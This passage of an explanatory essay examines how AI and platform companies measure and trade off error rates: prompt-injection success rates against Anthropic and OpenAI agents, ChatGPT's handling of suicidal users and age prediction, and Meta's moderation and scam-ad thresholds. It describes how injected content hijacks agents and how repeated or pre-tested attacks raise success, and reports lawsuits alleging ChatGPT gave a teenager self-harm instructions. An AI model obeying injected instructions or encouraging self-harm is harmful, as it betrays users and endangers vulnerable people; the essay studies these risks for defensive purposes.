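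The older safeguards barely helped against the new attacks, reducing the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. In the original test, they had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded without them. A customer who had bought the product because of the 1.4% figure would have been relying on defences that worked mainly against attacks Anthropic already knew about.

Newer models did much better. When probes scanned incoming text and a classifier checked each action, attacks in the harder test never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had already reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But when Anthropic turned off the additional safeguards, the stronger attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, so a perfect score on one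 set of attacks did not mean the model was immune.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reported another perfect browser result. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. By the 3/n rule, attackers could still succeed in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios. Anthropic's testers had developed these attacks against an older model, and the company warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

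Results also vary with the task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat, but more often on attacks that came through tools and outside content. A company buying an agent to read its email needs the failure rate for the second kind of attack. In September OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections".

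### One attempt and many attempts

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

In published tests, repeated attempts also succeed far more often than single ones, but less often than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports them for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares these results with the system card's coding results for Fable 5.1 with probes.

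| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 12.80% | 200 | nearly 100% | 90% (36 of 40 scenarios) |

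The formula fails because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once, because repeating an attack on a safe task never works. An attacker who knew which task was vulnerable would succeed on the first attempt.

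Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker sends the same message to many people, because a message that hijacks one agent will probably hijack others like it. Attackers can first test messages on their own copy of the product and send only one that works, so a company can't use the success rate per attempt to predict how many of its employees' agents an attacker will hijack.

Anthropic's coding tests deliberately favoured the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests. Real attackers rarely know the target so well, and making 200 attempts might attract attention. But the tests exposed a weakness in how the safeguards work together, because a fallback meant to prevent hacking made the agent easier to hijack. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier sent most of the coding requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Without the probes, every successful attack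 by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The fallback made no such difference on Gray Swan's separate benchmark.

### Limiting what the agent can touch

Suppose a company's agents read 250,000 emails a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1.4% of attacks succeed. The company should expect 25 attacks a day and about one success every three days. This average holds even if the attacks' outcomes aren't independent of each other, but only if the success rate stays at 1.4%. Anthropic later measured a rate of 16.7% for the same model, which would mean about four successes a day.

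If safety teams tell leaders to assume that the agent will sometimes fail and to restrict what it can access, they don't have to rely on a failure rate that may soon change. An executive can ask what an attacker could do with the agent's permissions, and the company's own staff can check the answer. If the agent can draft payments but can't send them, a hijacked agent can't empty an account by itself. A person might still approve a fraudulent payment, so the restriction reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

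Customers still need percentages to choose between products. Two agents with identical permissions have the same worst case, but the one that attackers hijack a hundred times as often will do far more damage. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the best model from another developer. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, using attacks from public competitions. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and British and American government institutes helped write a paper describing one of these competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

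Restrictions also make an agent less useful. OpenAI advises users not to ask an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, yet many people would want an agent for that. A safety team that recommends restrictions should tell executives which tasks the agent could no longer do, so they can weigh the loss against the risk.

### Whether the warning moves the risk to customers

OpenAI also advised Atlas users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check carefully before confirming purchases or emails. If a hijacked agent leaks someone's tax records, the company can point to its warning. But the company designed the agent, chose to sell it and can test and retrain it, while the customer can do little except use it cautiously. The NCSC wrote for organisations with security staff, which most people managing their own email don't have.

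Willison (2025) argued for a much stricter standard when Anthropic piloted its browser agent. Mitigations had reduced the success rate of attacks in autonomous mode from 23.6% to 11.2%, but he called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining that releasing such agents was a good idea without "100% reliable protection". The case for demanding zero is stronger here than for most filters, because people already manage their email without agents. A company that waits for a safer product loses some convenience but keeps a working service.

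The best argument for telling customers is that they bear the risk whether or not the supplier admits it, and keeping quiet would leave them less able to protect themselves. Customers also know things that the supplier doesn't, such as which inbox contains the plans for a merger, so they have to make some of the decisions about access themselves.

This justifies the warning but doesn't justify leaving most of the precautions to users. According to David C, SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches. Website visitors did not have to become more careful about what they typed. Agent suppliers could similarly give each customer narrow permissions by default and make broader access a deliberate choice.

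Anthropic now gives its browser agent more autonomy by default. During the pilot, the agent asked users before taking high-risk actions. In the general release, a classifier approves actions it rates as safe, unless the user switches back to manual approval. Anthropic's test results make this a reasonable default for ordinary tasks, but the classifier can make mistakes, and David C recommends fixed rules instead. Administrators on Anthropic's plan for large organisations can restrict the agent to approved websites, which limits where it can go even when the classifier is wrong.

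## ChatGPT and suicide risk: small percentages and large numbers of people

Restricting what an agent can access limits how much money or private data its user loses if it is hijacked, but it doesn't protect someone considering suicide from a chatbot's harmful reply, because the danger is in the conversation itself. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in their conversations and how often its newest model responded to them properly. It put the number having these conversations at 0.15% of weekly users, which the company called "extremely rare" and news outlets reported as more than a million people a week.

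### OpenAI's estimates in percentages and in people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of conversation. For each kind, the company tested the August and October versions of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, on more than 1,000 difficult examples. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier in October. It also gives two measures of how far failures fell, one calculated from the test scores and the other OpenAI's estimate for live use.

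| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Met the standard, August | Met the standard, October | Fall in failures, test | Fall in failures, live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

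Adding the three counts would overstate the total, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. Multiplying a weekly count by 52 would also overstate the yearly number of people, because many of them may appear in more than one week.

ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) and Sky News' *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* (2025) both put the count in the headline, where it is easier to picture than 0.15%. The count also shows how much harm a low failure rate could do. If one in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people received a dangerous reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

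The conversations are hard to find because such a small percentage of users have them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of users would add 400,000 people to the count, equal to a third of the reported total. The estimate counts explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at their plans.

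Neither number measures harm that ChatGPT caused, because both include people whom the chatbot directed to a crisis line and people who would have had the same thoughts without it. However, a news report, *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent*, describes the estimate as one of OpenAI's most direct statements on how AI can make mental health problems worse.

### How clinicians set the standard

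More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI define a good reply by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies and advising the company. OpenAI then produced detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour. The 91% figure comes from an automated grader that scored the test replies against that standard. In a separate comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

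The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. With only two options, desirable or undesirable, they would sometimes agree by chance. If they approved about half the replies, their agreement after correcting for chance would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54, below the 0.55 for the borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents*.

Psychiatrists might disagree about how soon a reply should mention a crisis line, but they are unlikely to disagree that a reply shouldn't encourage a teenager to die. The 91% figure doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes closer, because it reports how often replies avoided content that the company's policies forbid. On a hard test of requests for self-harm instructions, the October model avoided such content 89.0% of the time, up from 80.5%. An automated grader still found forbidden content in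 11% of replies on that test, which should worry a leader more than a 9% rate of imperfect replies.

OpenAI's post gives no figure for the opposite error, in which the model treats a harmless conversation as a crisis. A novelist who receives a helpline number loses little, but a false alarm does more harm if it triggers a message to a parent.

### Why 9% of a hard test is not 9% of people

If 91% of test replies met the standard, 9% did not. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, a digest of the ABC7 story, presents the 9% as the rate at which ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help. A reader could easily multiply 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

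OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Applying them to all conversations is like estimating a hospital's death rate from its intensive care unit. OpenAI had good reason to make the test hard, because when failures are rare, an ordinary sample contains too few of them to show whether a new model is better.

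The table gives some evidence that test results differ from results in ordinary use. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in ordinary use. The improvement on the test may look larger partly because OpenAI built the test from conversations that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to start with a low score.

The multiplication also applies a failure rate for replies to a count of people. Suppose each person at risk receives 20 replies in a week and failures are independent (both assumptions are invented). If 0.1% of ordinary replies fail, about 2% of these people, or 24,000, will receive at least one bad reply. If 1% fail, about 18% will, or nearly 220,000. The true number could therefore be well below or well above 108,000. Nobody outside the company can work out which, because OpenAI's post gives only how much the failure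 rate in live use fell, not the rate itself.

OpenAI's later system cards deal with part of this problem. The GPT-5.1 card, from November 2025, separates live measurements from tests that OpenAI calls closer to a "worst case". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of real traffic, with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated how often the result contained forbidden content. An official could use that rate to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. But because the model rewrote only the last reply, the test can't show whether it would have led someone towards despair over several months, as some families allege ChatGPT did.

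### What parents and officials asked for

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told AI companies, "Don't hurt kids. That is an easy bright line", in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "One child harmed is one too many" (Washington Examiner, *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). He was referring to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April. Raine's parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions.

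Charbel Habib questioned whether a chatbot should talk to children at all. His 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide after three months of conversations in which, according to the family's lawsuit, ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In a statement released by Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring the case, Habib accepted that AI would help cure cancer and raise productivity. But he said that "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old" and asked what purpose such a chat served.

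OpenAI could achieve zero harmful replies to children by not serving them, and if Habib is right that these conversations do children little good, they would lose little. The company's admission that its safeguards are imperfect would then be a reason to keep children away. A school would dismiss a counsellor who encouraged even one pupil to die, however well the counsellor had helped the others. Parents who accept a small risk from surgery do so for their child's benefit, after a doctor has explained the risk, whereas with a chatbot the company decides what failure rate to accept, and the child may not know that there is one.

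Some legislators wanted to remove the product too. US senators from both parties sponsored the GUARD Act, a bill to ban minors from AI companion chatbots and require companies to verify users' ages.

The main argument against a ban is that refusing to respond can also harm a child. Blocking a request for help with a weapon does no meaningful harm to the person asking. But a teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else, and a good reply could lead them to a crisis line or a parent. A ban would also push some teenagers to pose as adults and lose whatever protections the teen version offers. This argument would be more convincing with evidence of how many teenagers ChatGPT has steered towards help, but OpenAI's October post has none.

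"One too many" can also be a demand about how a company responds to failures. A company could treat every harmful reply to a suicidal child as a defect that it must investigate, fix and pay for, without promising never to produce another. Bonta's conduct was compatible with this reading. He did not insist that OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, and Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed that teenagers and adults need different standards of privacy and freedom.

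### How OpenAI answered, and the lawsuits of 2026

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits on subjects such as suicide and romantic chat, in August 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said in February that a California court had combined a number of lawsuits against the company and that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The company promised to start with the facts and asked people to reserve judgment. In June, Florida became the first state to sue, and eight more states followed on 14 October.

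The eight states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for different ages. It added that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

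That reply is true, but it addresses only part of the complaint. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about whether ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. A company can make a product as safe as possible and still overstate its safety. The Raines also accused OpenAI of weakening its self-harm safeguards in the weeks before their son died. If a court finds that it did, the company will have to defend that decision, and arguing that perfection is impossible won't help. No court had ruled on these claims when the states sued.

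The best outside evidence on the teen product is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which came out a week before the states' lawsuits. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with the same prompts before and after the August launch, more than 4,000 in all. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the teen version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's without triggering any alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe version.

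ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". That could explain the missing alerts. It is less clear that it explains the missed referrals, because those depend on what ChatGPT tells the teenager. The institute also says it confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode before retesting. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

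Even this critic accepts less than perfection. The institute sets a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms it calls "Red Lines", and ChatGPT fell short on three. A safety team could discuss a 95% standard with its leaders much more easily than a demand for zero, but it would still have to explain why the other 5% is tolerable, and the difficulty of the test would not be enough of a reason.

### Age prediction and which mistake to prefer

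ChatGPT can apply its rules for teenagers only to users it recognises as teenagers, and many teenagers give a false age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses signals such as account age, hours of activity and stated age to estimate whether a user is under 18. When the company isn't confident, it applies the teen rules. In effect, it has set a low threshold for "minor", so it wrongly restricts more adults but misses fewer children.

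The two mistakes have very different consequences. An adult in teen mode loses access to some content and can get it back by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. A child in adult mode loses protections and has no reason to report the error. Complaints will therefore come mostly from adults, so a company that tuned the system by counting them would move the threshold the wrong way. The adults still have a real grievance. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many object less to the extra step than to handing over personal details because a chatbot misjudged them.

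Early in 2026, the system still treated about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that is about 12 million children. If the system also mistook 5% of some 800 million adults for minors (the 5% is invented for illustration), it would restrict 40 million adults, more than three for every child it missed.

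Whether 12% is tolerable depends on what adults can see. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, which would have made each missed child a more serious failure even if the age model stayed the same. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and OpenAI postponed it indefinitely.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests also cast doubt on how consistently OpenAI errs on the side of caution. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. New accounts give the model little behaviour to judge, but OpenAI had said it would choose the safer version when information was incomplete. Mandatory age checks, as in the GUARD Act, would probably catch more of these accounts, but they would also require every adult user to prove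 their age. At present, only adults whom the model mistakes for minors have to do so.

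## Meta's content moderation: how certain a system must be before it acts

Facebook has been choosing between missed harm and wrongful removal for longer than any chatbot company. According to its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, governments and the press spent years pushing it to take more down. In January 2025 he decided that it was taking down too much, and announced that its filters would need higher confidence before removing a post. Facebook's owner, Meta, also sets a confidence threshold for banning fraudulent advertisers, but it has a financial interest in that threshold because it earns money from the ones it misses.

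### The 99% that Zuckerberg gave the Senate

In April 2018 Senator John Thune asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg replied that hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI because so much depends on nuances of language, according to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018). He was optimistic that tools would handle some of those nuances within five to ten years. Until then, he said, there was "a higher error rate than I'm happy with".

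Zuckerberg contrasted this with terrorist propaganda. He said that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, its AI systems flagged 99% before any human saw it. The figure left out propaganda that nobody found, so it didn't measure how much of all terrorist propaganda Facebook caught, though a senator could easily have understood it that way.

### Proactive rate, capture rate and prevalence

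Zuckerberg used a measure that Facebook calls the proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) reported that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95%.

The capture rate, a form of recall, is the share of all hateful content that the company removes. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published estimates of it from leaked documents. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of the Journal's report, a team of employees estimated in March 2021 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 3% to 5% of hate speech views. For violence and incitement, the figure was 0.6%. In 2019 a senior engineer had put the hate speech figure at 2% and doubted that it could rise above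 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy.

Facebook can have a high proactive rate and a low capture rate at the same time because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts in a month, and Facebook's filters find 3,880 of them. The table compares two cases, one in which the company removes another 1,000 posts after user reports and one in which it removes only another 120. All the counts are invented.

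| | Many user reports | Few user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed after a filter found them | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 1,000 | 120 |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 97% |
| Capture rate | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The proactive rate rises by 17 points even though the filters are no better and more hate speech stays up. Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. According to the Journal, the company cut the time that reviewers spent on hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

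Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, replied within days in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He conceded that the proactive rate, by then above 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but defended the low rate of removal as a choice. Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would take down more posts by people describing hate speech they had suffered or condemning it. The system could still show a post below the threshold to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. The leaked figure of 3% to 5% therefore understates how much hate speech Facebook acted on.

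Rosen wanted outsiders to judge the company by prevalence, the share of content views that include a violation. Facebook estimates it by drawing a random sample of views and having reviewers label them. Counting views gives more weight to a viral post than to one that few people see. The prevalence of hate speech was 0.10% to 0.11% when Kantor first published it in 2020, and Rosen reported that it had fallen to 0.05%, or five views per 10,000.

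If the leaked estimates were right, removal explains little of that fall. Preventing 5% of all views of hate speech would have lowered prevalence only from about 0.053% to 0.050%. Most of the fall may have come from showing suspect posts to fewer people, as Rosen suggested.

Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it rises when the system misses violations, but it is an average across all users. If hate speech were spread evenly, someone who sees 200 posts a day would come across it about once every ten days, but a member of a group that bigots target might see it daily. Prevalence also depends on what reviewers count as a violation, which became important when Meta changed its rules.

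### The higher threshold of January 2025

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme and drop some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and the company would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing content.

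"The reality is that this is a tradeoff," he said, and Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts. He also said that if the systems wrongly removed just 1% of posts, that would affect millions of people. Critics later used the same method against OpenAI's 0.15%, converting a small percentage into a large number of people.

Zuckerberg attributed the timing partly to politics, calling the recent elections a "cultural tipping point". That doesn't make the new threshold wrong, since the false alarms were real. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes. It also noted reports from that same week that Meta's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions evenly, not only on contested topics in US politics.

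The plan made users' reports more important, and Meta had handled at least one kind badly. According to documents Reuters obtained, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. Meta may handle reports of bullying or hate speech better, but Zuckerberg gave no figure for them.

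### What happened to the two errors

Meta said in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had since fallen by half, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation was largely unchanged.

Halving mistakes is less impressive if the company also halves removals. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50%, including those for hateful content and bullying. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 500, 75 of them wrongly. It makes half as many mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong, and it takes down 425 fewer posts that broke the rules. The real figures may be better, because the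 reported fall in mistakes covers only the United States and removals did not halve in every category.

Meta published its precision for the first time in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of removals that were correct at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The implied error rates are near the lower end of the "one to two in ten" from a year earlier, so precision may have improved a little or hardly at all. Meta also expressed the same errors as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives totals of over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in three months. Together that is more than 570,000 a day, after Meta had spent a year trying to reduce such mistakes.

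The effect on misses is less clear. A higher threshold should let more violations through, as Zuckerberg had predicted, yet Meta reported stable prevalence in most areas. The digital rights group SMEX argued that the figures probably did not reflect what was on the platforms, because Meta had changed its rules at the same time. Suppose people used to see five hateful posts in every 10,000 views, and the new rules allow two of those five. If weaker filtering lets through two more posts that the new rules still ban, Meta will again report five in 10,000. Under the old rules, it would have reported at least seven.

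Labelling also affects the figures. In the third quarter, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. That may well be right, but if training can raise measured prevalence, small changes in it are weak evidence of how well the filters work. To test Meta's explanation, reviewers would have to label the same random sample of views under both the old and new rules. Meta's summary of its third-quarter results contains no such comparison.

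Meta does not publish a capture rate either. For hateful conduct, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content the company acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. The leaked documents show that employees could estimate how much the systems caught in 2019 and 2021, so Meta has a method for producing the figure. From 2026, the company publishes these reports twice a year instead of four times.

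Better filters could eventually make this choice easier. Meta says that in one test, the newest language models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It says it will move much of its moderation to such models over the next few years.

### The 95% rule for scam advertisers

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints this story and two later ones, all based on internal documents. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned the company about $7 billion a year.

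A 95% threshold minimizes expected harm only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm (F) as leaving a fraudster in place (M). This assumes that the scores are accurate, so that nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% really are fraudsters. If an advertiser is fraudulent with probability p, a ban does less expected harm than inaction when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. The break-even point is p = F ÷ (F + M), which equals 0.95 when F is 19 times M.

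So the rule makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business is 19 times as bad as letting one fraudster carry on. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, and a ban is a heavier penalty than removing a single post, so Meta has reason to set a higher bar for it. But one fraudster can rob many people. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month in advertising revenue. A ratio of 19 to 1 looks much too high from a user's point of view. It is easier to understand from Meta's, since the company loses advertising fees when it bans an honest business and keeps them when it misses a fraudster.

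When Meta thought an advertiser was likely a fraudster but was less than 95% certain, it charged the advertiser more to win its ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". This resembles the way Facebook shows doubtful posts to fewer people, except that Meta collects the penalty. Penalty bids weaken the 19-to-1 argument, because M then covers only the harm that remains after the penalty. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

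### Thresholds set by revenue

According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit.

Under such a limit, every false alarm reduces how much fraud the team can still block. If half the revenue it blocked came from honest advertisers, it could stop only half as much fraud before reaching the limit. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", so the $135 million limit was less than 4% of that income. The limit was probably looser in practice, because Meta can recover some of the money from a blocked ad by selling the space to the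 next bidder.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the documents a "selective view" and said that another of their estimates, that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned ads, was "rough and overly-inclusive". He declined to give a corrected figure. Meta's plan to reduce that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 gives some support to his claim about the 0.15%, because a strict limit would make the reduction hard to achieve unless other ads replaced most of the lost revenue.

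Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Neither number measures the share of scams Meta misses. Reports may fall because people stop reporting when nobody responds, and calculating the share missed would also require the total number of scams, not just the number removed.

The best evidence that many of the misses were avoidable comes from Meta's business in China. In the second half of 2024, a special team more than halved the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads, from 19% to 9%. Meta then paused the team's work after "follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, and disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

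Taiwan reduced scam ads by threatening to fine platforms for the ones they missed. It ordered platforms to verify every advertiser and set the fine at $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's whole profit there, and Meta complied. The Taiwanese government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it was also scanning ads itself. In Meta's own tests, verification led to an immediate fall of up to 29% in the places that required it. Some of the harm moved elsewhere, because Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries.

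Regulators in Japan were checking for fraud by searching Meta's public library of ads. To manage what they called "prevalence perception", Meta's staff worked out the likely search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. By the end they had gone four days without finding one. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads it deleted, but an official who saw an empty page of results learned little about the ads that other search terms would have found.

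### Who chose and who was told

Meta also applies different standards to different customers. According to Reuters, a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. When a filter flagged ads from Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ads stayed up until a human had checked them, which could take days or never happen.

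Politicians, celebrities and other prominent users get a similar second look under Meta's cross-check programme. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* that the programme covered 13,500 US accounts in 2020. Meta's longtime head of content policy told a New Mexico jury in September 2026 that leaving some violating posts up for days during the extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a prominent user's post, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*. A wrongful removal brings an immediate complaint from somebody powerful, while the people who see a harmful post during the review may never know that Meta had already flagged it.

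| Decision | Who suffers from misses | Who suffers from false alarms | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bar for removing hate speech | People whom the posts attack | People who quote or condemn hate speech | Rosen explained it after a leak |
| Higher bar for posts from 2025 | Users who see more harmful posts | Users whose posts Meta still removes by mistake | Zuckerberg announced it |
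| 95% certainty before banning an advertiser | People whom fraudsters rob | Honest advertisers | Reuters reported it from internal documents |
| Extra review for prominent accounts | Users who see a harmful post while it waits | Prominent users | The Wall Street Journal reported it from leaked documents in 2021 |

Meta made all of these decisions itself. It was most open in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced the higher threshold and acknowledged that more harm would get through, though he did not estimate how much. It was least open about advertisers, where its own interest was greatest. Even inside the company, knowledge was incomplete. Zuckerberg said that he had not seen the cross-check list, and Stone could not establish whether Zuckerberg had received a briefing that staff prepared for him on how blocked scams moved between countries.

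### What courts decided in 2026

People who lost money to scam ads have had little success in court. In June a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims. The second judge based the ruling on which law applied and did not decide whether Meta should have caught the ads.

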